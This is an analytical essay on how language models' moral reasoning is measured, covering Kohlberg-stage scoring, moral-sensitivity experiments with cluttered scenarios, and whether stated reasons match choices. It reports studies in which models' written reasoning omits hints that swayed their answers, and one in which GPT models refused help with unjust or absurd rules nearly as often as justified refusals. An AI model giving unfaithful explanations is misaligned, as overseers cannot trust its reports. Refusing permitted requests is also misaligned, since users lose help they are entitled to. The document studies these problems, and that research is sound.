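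The models' choices depended heavily on the dilemma. They nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, nearly always followed it in the doctor dilemma, and were more divided over Heinz and the lifeboat. The researchers call the models' consistency "near-robotic" and conclude that the models' answers depend on training instead of the problem, but their own data on choices are evidence against that conclusion.

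The statistic behind "near-robotic" is also hard to interpret. It is an intraclass correlation, which the paper reports as above 0.90 for every model. But according to an appendix, the calculation treated the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters. It therefore measures how consistently the same models score higher across dilemmas, and it gives one figure for the whole group instead of one per model. If all 13 models had the same underlying average, the correlation would be close to zero, however uniform their answers were. One caption also describes DeepSeek V3.1's figure as notably low, which conflicts with the claim that every model exceeded 0.90. The dilemma averages differ by only a third of a stage, which is better evidence of uniformity.

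Kohlberg expected people to reason at about the same stage whatever the story, so it is awkward to score language models on his scale and then treat it as a fault if they stay at one stage. Some of his critics doubt the stages because, they argue, people's reasoning does vary from story to story.

### Whether the choices contradict the reasons

Moral decoupling, in which a model's choice contradicts its stated reasons, would be good evidence for the hypothesis, because such an answer is faulty on any theory of morality. But detecting it requires assigning a stage to each choice, and Kohlberg's scheme allows either choice at every stage. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* instead divides choices into rule-breaking and rule-following, and treats rule-breaking as the choice that matches post-conventional reasons.

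A model might advise the doctor to tell the truth because patients have a right to make their own decisions. This is a coherent, post-conventional reason for following a rule. An answer would contradict itself if it argued that life outranks property and then concluded that Heinz should let his wife die. To count such contradictions, a grader has to check whether each argument supports its conclusion.

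### Whether post-training supplies the language

Raters may reward high-stage language. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) asked 749 Dutch and Russian students to sort statements by moral sophistication. The students' order matched Kohlberg's. If the people who rate chatbots' answers have similar taste, post-training will make Stage 5 and 6 reasons more common.

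The comparison between models supports this idea less than the researchers suggest. They use Qwen3-30B Coder as a partial control because they think its training included less moral feedback. Its moral vocabulary was sparser, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than that of six other models, including Qwen3-32B, a model of about the same size from the same company. The type of training had no reliable effect on stage overall.

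A better control would be a base model, which has had no post-training. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei investigate whether base models already have a capacity for moral reasoning that can be elicited without human labels. If base models gave as many Stage 5 and 6 answers as chatbots, the language in those answers would have to come from the original training text. That would remove the fourth premise, but it wouldn't show that base models reason.

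### Essays, interviews and the human percentages

Kohlberg's interviewers could ask what a person meant, but the model judges had only a written answer. This matters most at the top of the scale. Crain reports that Kohlberg warned against placing people at Stage 5 because of the words they use. People at Stage 4 also often mention a "right to life", but they think the right comes from an authority such as the Bible. An interviewer can check for this by asking whether the right would still exist if that authority ranked property above life, whereas a judge who reads only "everyone has a right to life" has to guess which stage the answer reflects.

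Kohlberg found nobody who consistently reasoned at Stage 6, and he decided that his dilemmas couldn't distinguish it from Stage 5. He therefore dropped Stage 6 from the scoring manual, at least temporarily, and scored all post-conventional answers as Stage 5. The model judges, however, put 31 percent of the answers at Stage 6 based on single essays.

The three judges gave similar average stages (5.35, 5.42 and 5.47), but they could still have disagreed about the stage of many individual answers. They also didn't score any human transcripts. If they placed ordinary adults at Stage 5 as well, much of the gap between models and people would disappear.

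The source of the human percentages is unclear. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* cites the Moral Machine experiment and the wider literature on moral development for its human baseline. But the Moral Machine recorded whom people would save, but not their reasons, so it can't be used to determine anyone's stage.

The percentages resemble the results of some interview studies. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24* describes one that followed only males from fairly well-off families. Their use of Stage 4 reasoning increased steadily through adolescence and early adulthood, and they gave few Stage 5 reasons.

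The method also affects how advanced people's moral reasoning appears. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, think Stages 5 and 6 are rare in interviews partly because people get credit only for ideas they can explain. On the Defining Issues Test, average adults get a P-score of 40 to 46, though this is a share of each person's ranked choices and isn't directly comparable with the 20 percent in the human reference. Models rarely have trouble putting ideas into words, so open questions lower people's scores more than models' scores.

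### Recomputing the divergence

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* summarises the gap between models and people with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P is the distribution of the models' answers over the six stages, Q is the human distribution, and M is their average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

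For the percentages in the stage table, KL(P ‖ M) is 0.371 and KL(Q ‖ M) is 0.340. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is their average, about 0.36 bits. Some software returns its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.60 here. The paper reports a mean of 0.71.

These numbers don't necessarily conflict, because 0.71 is an average over separate models. A model that gives only Stage 5 answers diverges from the human reference by 0.68, and a model that gives only Stage 6 answers diverges by 0.86, but their pooled answers diverge by 0.63. Pooling can therefore make the models look closer to the human reference than they are individually.

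Other figures in the paper are harder to reconcile. One caption gives the models' divergences as about 0.20 to 0.76, while another puts them all above 0.60. A breakdown by model shows Stage 4 answers only for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, at about 11 percent each, and almost no answers below Stage 4. That would put less than 2 percent of all answers below Stage 5, compared with 14 percent in the stage table. The mean divergence calculated from this breakdown is about 0.61, or 0.78 as a distance, and neither matches the reported 0.71.

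The models clearly gave far more Stage 5 and 6 answers than the human reference contains, whichever figure is right. But the size of the divergence also depends on that reference. If instead 2, 5, 10, 38, 30 and 15 percent of people's answers were at Stages 1 through 6, respectively, the pooled divergence would fall from 0.36 to about 0.15 bits.

### Disputes about the scale among humans

Kohlberg based his stages on interviews with 72 boys from Chicago. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that his scale undervalues care for particular people, which she thought was more prominent in women's moral thinking. Someone who worries about what prison would do to Heinz's marriage may score at Stage 3, below someone who compares the wife's rights with the druggist's. Later reviews found little difference between men's and women's scores, but this finding doesn't settle whether thinking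 about rights is more advanced than thinking about relationships.

John Snarey raised a similar problem about culture in his 1985 review of research in many countries. Stage 5 was rare or missing in traditional village communities, and Snarey thought the scoring could overlook principled reasons that put the community first. Even so, Snarey and Samuelson (2021) describe Kohlberg's ideas as revolutionary. The same problem arises with religion. Rest and colleagues exclude moral views from the post-conventional category if they don't allow anyone to question God's will, so a believer who reasons carefully from such a view can't reach the top of their scale.

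It is also debatable whether better moral thinking must appeal to more abstract principles. Rest and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's experience on a US commission that drew up rules for research on human subjects. The 11 commissioners could agree about particular cases, but not about the principles that justified their judgements.

Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton proposed in 2005 that psychologists replace Kohlberg's approach with one closer to how people use morality in everyday life. Gibbs (2006) replied that this was premature, but accepted that some of their questions were legitimate and that many of Kohlberg's successors also found Kohlberg's model inadequate. The evidence on the order of the stages is mixed. The students in Boom and colleagues' study sorted the statements as Kohlberg predicted, but Hofmann, Miller and Epstein's *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*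 found no clear order in the Defining Issues Test responses of 234 people in three age groups.

### What the stages can show about models

Kohlberg's scale has some support as a measure of human development because people tend to reach higher stages as they get older, but there is no such evidence for models. If critics are right that the scale favours abstract talk about rights and principles, it will also raise models' scores more than most people's, since models produce such talk easily. A Stage 5 score is therefore weaker evidence about a model's reasoning than about a person's.

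The stages are still useful for classifying the reasons that models give, which doesn't require assuming that Stage 5 is better than Stage 3. A developer could check whether a new version of a chatbot appeals to the law more often than the old one, or gives different kinds of reasons in Hindi and English. If nearly every answer is about rights and universal principles, the developer may also want to check whether the chatbot neglects loyalty, promises or the needs of a particular family.

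Researchers could also test the ventriloquism hypothesis more directly by giving the model judges impressive-sounding nonsense about human dignity, similar to the meaningless items in the Defining Issues Test, and checking whether they place it at Stage 6.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes pairs of dilemmas in which the high-stage language supports the wrong choice. For example, a man has promised to feed his neighbour's cat over the weekend but would rather go to a concert. He explains at length that every person has a fundamental right to autonomy. A friend tells him that the cat will go hungry and that he gave his word. A model that has learned only to favour high-stage language should tend to side with the man, while one that follows the facts should tell him to feed the cat. In the other dilemma, the neighbour has come home early and is feeding the cat herself, so the man can go to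 the concert.

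## Whether ready-made scenarios test moral competence

Whoever writes a moral dilemma does part of the respondent's work. The writer of the Heinz story decided which facts to include, and the interviewer's first question is about the theft, so respondents don't have to work out that they should think about the theft. Outside a test, people often have to notice a moral question before they can answer it. Researchers use the term "moral sensitivity" for the ability to notice, unprompted, which features of a situation matter morally.

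Here is an invented case, written as a tidy dilemma.

> Ruth, a home carer, discovers that her elderly client's grandson is stealing the client's pension. The client begs her to keep it secret because he is afraid of losing his only family. Should Ruth respect his wishes or report the theft?

And here is how the same case might reach Ruth on an ordinary morning.

> Ruth gets to Mr Adeyemi's flat at ten past nine because the lift is broken again. He tells her about a swimming race he won in 1961. She makes porridge, and he asks for half a bowl so that the oats will last until Thursday. The radio is playing on the stand where the television used to be. His grandson's new leather jacket is hanging over a chair. "He looks after the bank card now," says Mr Adeyemi. "He's a good boy." It starts to rain. Ruth gives him his tablets and begins to fill in the visit sheet, and he asks her not to write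 anything about the food. What should Ruth do next?

In an appendix, Kilov and colleagues list five ways a typical vignette helps the reader. The writer keeps only the morally relevant facts, describes them in loaded words such as "steal", presents them as a dilemma with a question at the end, and leaves out incidental details such as the weather and the furniture. Fifth, readers expect a storyteller to mention only what is relevant, so they treat whatever is left as important.

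The tidy version of Ruth's morning does all five. In the longer version, the reader has to connect the porridge, the television, the jacket and the bank card even to suspect theft, and the suspicion could be wrong, since the television may be at the repair shop. A good answer to the longer version would begin with finding out more, whereas in the tidy version the facts are already settled. The longer version still gives some help, because a suspicious reader will wonder why it mentions a missing television.

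### Tidy vignettes and cluttered ones

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to test how much this help matters. The first used 12 published vignettes, including the Heinz dilemma. Six models and 22 people recruited online listed up to five features that the character should consider, divided 100 points among those features by importance and gave a reason for each. They also recommended an action and said what else they would want to know. Each person answered three vignettes, so each vignette had four to six human answers. The researchers kept only the best human answer to each vignette but used each model's first answer.

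Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. The researchers analysed these choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every respondent a strength. The difference between two strengths converts into the probability that one respondent's answer beats the other's:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference))

GPT-4o was better than the human answers at spotting the relevant features. Its advantage was 0.33 in log-odds, so its probability of winning a comparison was 1 / (1 + e^(−0.33)), or about 58 percent. This was the largest advantage in the experiment, and no model did reliably worse than people on any task. The typical person would probably have lost more often, because each human answer in the comparison was the best of about five.

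The second experiment used 12 new scenarios from an unpublished collection. The researchers had removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. In one scenario, Ethan visits a family to see whether their home is suitable for a rescue cat. The three children are thin, their clothes have holes in them, and they try to hug him. Boxes and bags cover the floor. The irrelevant details include a passing train, barking dogs, and Ethan's height and build. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, but nobody in the story asks whether it is suitable for children. When he tells his boss what he saw, she tells him not to mention it to anyone else.

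This time 12 professional philosophers also wrote answers, and 586 new assessors made the comparisons. The table gives the results for spotting relevant features as the probability of beating the non-experts' answer.

| Respondent | Published vignettes | New, cluttered scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no reliable difference |
| o1 | 56% | no reliable difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
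| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no reliable difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Philosophers | not included | no reliable difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than the non-experts at weighing the features. No respondent differed reliably from the non-experts at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the models fell short mostly in deciding what mattered.

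This is suggestive evidence for the objection, but there are reasons for caution. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025. Apart from the difference in clutter, the second experiment also had new stories, plainer language, different human writers and mostly British instead of mostly North American assessors. Because the models were scored relative to the human answers, they would also have appeared to get worse if the second group of people had written better answers.

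Each model gave only 12 answers per experiment, so two or three poor ones could have lowered its score noticeably. The assessors also didn't agree very strongly. In the second experiment, an average of 73 percent of those who compared the same two answers chose the same one. If eight people chose at random, the more popular answer would still get an average of 64 percent of their votes.

The assessors needed moral sensitivity too. An assessor who missed the state of the children in Ethan's story wouldn't give an answer much credit for mentioning it. This might be why the philosophers did no better than the non-experts, though it's also possible that training in philosophy doesn't help people notice things.

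Most of the new scenarios are also still partly ready-made. Many end with a question such as "What should Ethan do?", and one names both options by asking whether a man should follow his grandmother's request or keep her on life support.

### A survey of 69 evaluations

Few researchers have tested moral sensitivity directly. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models.

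| What the evaluation did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 | 96% |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| Used artificial dilemmas | 37 | 54% |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
| Tested moral sensitivity, at least indirectly | 23 | 33% |
| Used cases found in real life | 14 | 20% |
| Tested whether the model knew when it needed more information | 3 | 4% |

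By their count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and made them pick out the relevant details. They compare the usual method to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model" and grading it on the rest. Nobody has measured that percentage, and it seems too high for a case like Heinz, where people who have all the facts still disagree about what he should do. It is more accurate for Ruth's morning, where most of the difficulty is noticing the theft.

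Snoswell and colleagues recommend giving models the information that an agent would actually have, such as long recordings or the logs of an AI agent's work, without cutting it down to the moment when something important happens. They also recommend testing whether a model asks for missing facts, and checking whether its verdicts are reasonable, well supported and consistent across similar cases rather than whether they match a single right answer.

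Raw recordings are difficult to use because someone still has to establish what mattered in them. Lazar suggests starting with logs in which something morally relevant is known to have happened. People and more elaborate AI systems would identify the relevant features, and researchers would then check whether a model could find them on its own.

### Lazar's case for current models

In July 2026, Lazar wrote that today's systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". This is a big change from an earlier overview by his group, MINT Lab, which said, largely on the basis of the experiment with cluttered scenarios, that language models were weak at noticing what matters. Lazar now thinks that experiment was too small.

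As part of his argument, Lazar invites readers to take a moral problem to one of the best models. He expects them to get a more sensible answer than most people would give. That may well be true, but readers' impressions can reflect an answer's length and style, and Lazar himself distrusts human ratings for this reason.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant new experiment, which tested eight models released between February and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write thousands of short cases and kept 1,000, which they call MORPH-1K. Each model listed the morally relevant features of every case, first without distractions and then with them. The distractions were an unrelated anecdote before the case, irrelevant details inside it, or someone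 else's earlier conversation with a chatbot.

Using a model judge would have been circular, because the judge would need the ability the researchers were testing. They instead used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They matched each feature a model named in one version with the closest feature in the other, then averaged the similarities to get a score of at most 1.

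The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Feature lists for two unrelated cases averaged 0.61, so a model whose lists no longer reflected the case should score about that. A much smaller, older model did so under several of the distractions. The distractions often changed how many features the eight models listed, but apparently not what the lists were about. Lazar concludes that models "see right through the noise".

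However, an average can hide the loss of an important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features in the clean version. With the distraction added, nine still have a match with a similarity of 0.87, but the closest match for the tenth, the crucial one, scores 0.61. The average falls only from 0.87 to 0.844. The researchers also report no ceiling, such as the similarity between two lists that a model produced for the same clean case. If that ceiling were 0.86, the distractions would have had almost no effect, but if it were 0.95, their effect would have been noticeable.

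The distractions also left the dilemma explicit. In a sample case, Anika wants to pay an agency to look after her older relatives instead of dividing the work at a family ritual. The cluttered version adds a ticking clock, creaking chairs and a spoon tapping a glass, but it still says that the ritual pressures the same women into unpaid work and ends by stating the choice between respecting family structures and revising them. When the researchers had several cases to choose from, they kept those with the strongest moral vocabulary. MORPH-1K therefore shows that current models can ignore clutter around a stated problem, but this is only part of moral sensitivity, and a model could do it perfectly while failing to notice anything wrong in Mr Adeyemi's kitchen.

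MORPH-1K also isn't a replication of the earlier comparison with people, because no people took part. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a high score by giving the same generic list every time. They rely on earlier studies to establish that models do well on clean cases.

### Distractions that change verdicts

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, the source of MORPH-1K's anecdotes. They put short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant anecdotes before moral questions and recorded the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and three small open models. Some of the questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, an unpleasant anecdote lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action by an average of 30 percentage points.

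Most of that drop had little to do with unpleasantness, because the neutral stories also lowered the probability by at least 20 points. The mood of the story clearly mattered in another test, where models judged everyday behaviour. With unpleasant stories, Gemma 3 4B was 48 points more likely to call an act wrong than with no story, and 53 points more likely than with neutral stories.

These results are compatible with MORPH-1K. The small models had to choose an answer immediately, whereas the 2026 models could reason at length first. The two experiments also measured different things. A respondent may list the same considerations after a distraction but weigh them differently, and only the verdict would show the difference. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which lawnmower noise also made people less helpful, so a fair comparison would expose people and models to the same distractions.

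### Longer lists, video and rules that deserve to be broken

Lazar also relies on the experiment in which models wrote marking rubrics for moral dilemmas and covered most of the points in the experts' rubrics. Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the model or only the expert had included. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, the model's rubric had an average of 5.2 points that were missing from the expert's, and the expert's had an average of 2.3 that were missing from the model's.

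This is weaker evidence of moral sensitivity than it looks, because about four-fifths of the models' surplus consisted of practical advice, remarks on framing and reminders about uncertainty. Many of these points could apply to almost any dilemma, for example that an answer should connect its reasoning to its conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, the experts made slightly more unique points than the models (917 to 878), and they more often mentioned specific effects, such as damage to someone's career or reputation. The models could produce the elements of a good moral analysis, but this doesn't show that they identified more in the case itself.

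*NoRA* (2026), from Lazar's group, uses scenarios that are less ready-made. They are first-person videos, so models have to find the decision in what they see instead of reading a description of it. The group labelled 190 clips with the relevant features, possible reasons and sensible actions. Lazar makes no firm claim about how well models do, and there is no human baseline. The clips still give models a clue that something in them matters, because someone chose where each one begins and ends.

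Some of the experiments Lazar describes count against current models. In one, users asked for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd. GPT models refused these requests almost as often as ones they were clearly justified in refusing, while Grok seldom refused either kind. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two somewhat better. Lazar attributes these results to post-training rather than a lack of ability.

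Another experiment tested whether a model's preferences are coherent. Suppose a model has to choose between saving a painting and saving some number of lives. As the number rises, the model should choose the lives at least as often. The researchers used 100 series of seven outcomes like this and compared each outcome with 30 unrelated ones. The best models' choices followed the expected pattern 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a base model. Lazar had expected them to do better. He thinks this sort of coherence is now a more important problem than reasoning about single cases.

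His claim about the median human is plausible for short written cases that state the problem. Models from 2024 and early 2025 already did at least as well as selected human answers on such cases. But the published results don't support his other claim, that models beat people, "including philosophers", at identifying the relevant features of written vignettes. Philosophers took part only in the second experiment, where no model reliably beat even the non-experts at this task.

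### Dilemmas that models have seen before

A model may have seen a dilemma in its training data, which is a separate problem from the dilemma being presented with only the relevant details. Even a new dilemma can be presented that way, and a researcher could add irrelevant details to the Heinz story without making it unfamiliar to the model.

The two experiments that compared models with people replaced published, tidy scenarios with new, cluttered ones. Because both features changed at once, the models that did worse may have been affected more by the unfamiliar text than by the clutter. MORPH-1K separates these effects better because all its cases were new, and clutter alone made little difference. However, its models were also newer, so this result doesn't settle why the older ones did worse.

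A model can't repeat a memorized answer to a new scenario, but it can still reuse the standard points about the Heinz dilemma in a story about a widow who can't afford an antibiotic for her son. The scenarios from the second experiment may not be new to later models, because they are now in the paper's appendix, where developers can collect them as training data. Researchers can keep some scenarios private or generate new ones for each test, but new ones written by a language model may resemble the dilemmas in its training data.

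Researchers can estimate the effect of familiarity by writing new dilemmas that match well-known ones and giving both sets to models and people.

| Respondent | Well-known dilemmas | New, matched dilemmas | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8.0 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| People | 6.4 | 6.1 | 0.3 |

The drop in people's marks suggests that the new dilemmas are slightly harder. The model's marks fell by 1.1 points more than people's did, which estimates how much familiarity had helped it. The model still does better than people on the new dilemmas, but its lead shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.5. The researcher should also ask the people whether they knew the original stories, since some may have come across the Heinz dilemma in a psychology course.

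### In defence of tidy scenarios

Tidy scenarios give researchers control. To find out whether a promise affects a verdict, they can add one sentence about it to a five-sentence story and leave the rest unchanged. If the same sentence is on page nine of a long log, an unchanged verdict could mean either that the respondent considered the promise unimportant or that they never noticed it.

Clutter can also make a comparison less fair. People get tired and skim, so a model might beat them on a three-hour transcript because they lost patience. Researchers comparing moral reasoning may therefore have good reason to keep the reading short.

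Psychologists have also collected human answers to the standard dilemmas for decades, and new scenarios lack that record. Kilov and colleagues kept even their new scenarios short and centred on individuals, partly so that they could compare the results with earlier work. Anyone who rewrites the Heinz dilemma to hide the moral problem has to collect a new human baseline, because the old scores no longer apply.

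Noticing a problem and reasoning about it are different abilities, and it can be useful to test them separately. James Rest made this distinction, and his Defining Issues Test measures only judgement. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues tested sensitivity, the ability to notice a problem, by having dental students listen to recorded conversations with patients. The conversations contained ethical problems that nobody pointed out.

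A tidy scenario is therefore a reasonable test of how someone handles a moral problem once they know about it. Some people who consult a chatbot have already described their problem this way, although they may have left out whatever makes them look bad. An AI agent that handles a company's invoices would have to notice a moral problem without such a description.

Both kinds of scenario can go into one interview if the cluttered version comes first. Respondents would read about Ruth's morning and say what she should do next. Those who didn't mention the money would then be told that the grandson is taking the pension, and answer again. A model that misses the theft but gives excellent advice once told about it needs to get better at noticing. If it spots the theft straight away but advises Ruth to confront the grandson in front of Mr Adeyemi, its weakness is in deciding what to do.

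## Whether stated reasons match choices and conduct

Suppose a model advises Ruth to report the missing pension because Mr Adeyemi can't protect himself. The advice is sound, but his helplessness may not be why the model gave it. The model also might not act on that reason if a care company gave it Ruth's job. It might file the visit sheet without mentioning the food. Both doubts also apply to a person who gives the same advice.

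An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Graders can't detect an unfaithful explanation just by reading it, because it may still be an excellent argument. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* measured a different problem, the mismatch between the stage of a reason and the choice that came with it. Both are in the transcript, so graders can compare them.

### The reasons people give

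In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position might have affected their choice, virtually all of them denied it.

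The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues looked for something similar in moral judgement. One of their stories was about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that only 20 percent of the participants said at first that this was OK. An interviewer then argued against the reasons the others gave, and by the end 32 percent said it was OK. Many of the rest ended up saying that they just knew it was wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding, which means sticking to a moral judgement without being able to support it.

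Royzman and his co-authors think the participants did have reasons. Many didn't believe the story's claim that the siblings' relationship survived unharmed, an objection the interviewer had ruled out. Others thought incest was wrong in itself. After the researchers excluded everyone with such reasons, 14 people remained. Three disapproved, and only one did so in the stubborn, puzzled way that Haidt described.

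McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Just wrong?* that Haidt's study had just 30 participants and never appeared in a journal. They accept that dumbfounding may be rarer than he suggested, but argue that the rule Royzman and colleagues used to exclude people was wrong about half the time. In their own work, they counted only people who chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" as dumbfounded. In an Indian sample, 49 percent chose it at least once across four scenarios.

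According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Haidt also included the Heinz dilemma among his stories, as a case that people would reason about. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote his finding that it drew the fewest unsupported declarations. So people interviewed about Heinz can usually give a reason for their verdict, but that reason may have played no part in reaching it.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned back to the first page to explain some of their answers, a slip of paper hidden by the researchers had come away, reversing two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that the government shouldn't monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should.

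Sixty-nine percent of the participants missed at least one of the reversals, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Participants noticed reversals of strong opinions more often, but they still missed 31 percent of them when the original rating was a 1 or a 9.

An argument for monitoring email can't be what led someone to oppose it. A scorer who saw only the transcript couldn't know this. But the participants weren't necessarily making things up, because an informed person can see good reasons on both sides of such a question. Hall and colleagues suggest that the results may reflect openness to change as well as confusion.

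### The reasoning that models write out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so it might seem more trustworthy than an explanation a shopper gives after choosing.

To test whether a model's stated reasons match its choices, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that such hints swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on newer models in 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent.

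Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes both results and extends the test to 12 open-weight models. On 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly academic, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The low figures from 2025 therefore don't hold for all models. For hints that invited the model to agree with somebody, the rate across all 12 was 53.9 percent.

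A keyword count in the same study is more relevant to interviews. Acknowledgments of the hint appeared in the models' reasoning in about 87.5 percent of cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6 percent. Researchers who grade only the answers, as most do, would miss influences recorded in the reasoning. These rates are approximate, since Young had earlier found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

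Some researchers think the test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a remark that a professor favours B might lead a model to examine B more closely, find a sound argument for it, and choose B because of that argument. The written argument would be incomplete without the remark, but it would still have helped produce the answer.

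*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports biases that models don't mention in their reasoning, even when prompts are naturally worded and contain no planted hints. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still showed these biases.

### Inferring the reason from many choices

Another way to find out what drives a model's choices is to collect hundreds of them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high. From a model's earlier choices, the researchers estimated a weight for each attribute. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight times the difference between the options:

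contribution = weight × difference in level

Suppose a model's inferred weights are 1.2 for safety and 0.7 for efficacy. Drug A is one level better than drug B on safety and two levels better on efficacy, so safety contributes 1.2 and efficacy contributes 1.4. If the model chooses A and names safety as its reason, that doesn't match the inferred reason, which is efficacy.

The weights correctly predicted 80.4 percent of new choices, so the models chose systematically. But the attribute a model named matched the one inferred from its choices only 61 percent of the time.

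Interpreting that figure requires two adjustments, which point in opposite directions. The first is for cases where the weights predicted the wrong choice. In those cases the inferred attribute favoured the option the model had rejected, so the model's stated reason could hardly match it. Excluding them raises the match to about 76 percent. The second adjustment is for chance, because the chosen option was often better on only one or two attributes. If the researchers drew the options evenly from all the combinations they allowed, a model that named one of its choice's advantages at random would match about 60 to 70 percent of the time. The models' explanations were therefore only slightly more informative than a guess.

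None of these choices was a moral dilemma, but the method would also work for moral dilemmas. A researcher could write a few hundred versions of the Heinz story that vary the wife's chances, the drug's price, the druggist's need for money and the risk of prison. The researcher could then use the verdicts to find which features a respondent's answers depend on, and compare those with the reasons the respondent gave. Human respondents could do a shorter version.

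### Whether unfaithful explanations count only against models

Nobody in the stocking experiment named the real influence, whereas models named theirs between 25 and 90 percent of the time. This difference doesn't show that models are better at explaining themselves, because shoppers had to notice their own habit of choosing from the right, while the models' hints were written in their prompts. The researchers also designed these tests to catch unmentioned influences, so the results don't show how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary interviews.

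A fair comparison would use the same cue and the same measure for both. The cue could be an extra line in the Heinz story that says most participants so far have condemned the theft. Nisbett and Wilson used a measure that doesn't require asking anyone twice:

awareness ratio = people who report the influence / people whom it influenced

Comparing two groups gives an estimate of how many people the extra line influenced. Suppose 90 of 200 people condemn the theft without the line, and 120 of another 200 condemn it with the line. The line influenced about 30 people, so if six people mention it, the ratio of mentions to people influenced is 20 percent.

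People can also report an influence by guesswork. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such target words, the number of students who reported an influence ranged from 0 to 244 percent of the number who were influenced. Similarly, a model that mentions a hint may not be reporting the hint's effect.

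Unfaithful explanations are therefore a reason to trust transcripts from both people and models less. Graders can still compare how well each justifies a verdict, as long as they don't treat the justification as a record of how the verdict was reached. Hall and colleagues speculate that the opinions their participants argued for might have lasted if the researchers hadn't revealed the trick. If so, a reason that played no part in someone's first answer could still shape later ones. That would be a difference in people's favour, since a model that starts a new conversation without a record of the old one can't be influenced by the reasons it gave there.

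### What people do when the stakes are real

An explanation can accurately report why someone gave an answer without showing how they would act. Kohlberg expected people who reasoned at higher stages to act better too, and Augusto Blasi's review *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) gives him some support. It found that research on delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity broadly favoured a link between reasoning and action, with qualifications in each area. In one small study of whether people returned a questionnaire on time, everyone at Stage 5 did so, as did more than 70 percent of those at Stage 4 and about 30 percent of those at Stages 2 and 3.

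People at higher stages tend to act better, but people at any stage may still act worse than they say they would. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Participants could spend up to £1 per shock to weaken or prevent it, and could keep whatever was left, multiplied by up to ten. They then watched the volunteer's hand react on video, not knowing that it was a recording. Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said what they would do.

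| | Average amount kept | Share who kept any money |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | £1.53 | 7% |
| Real money and apparently real shocks | £12.52 | 100% |

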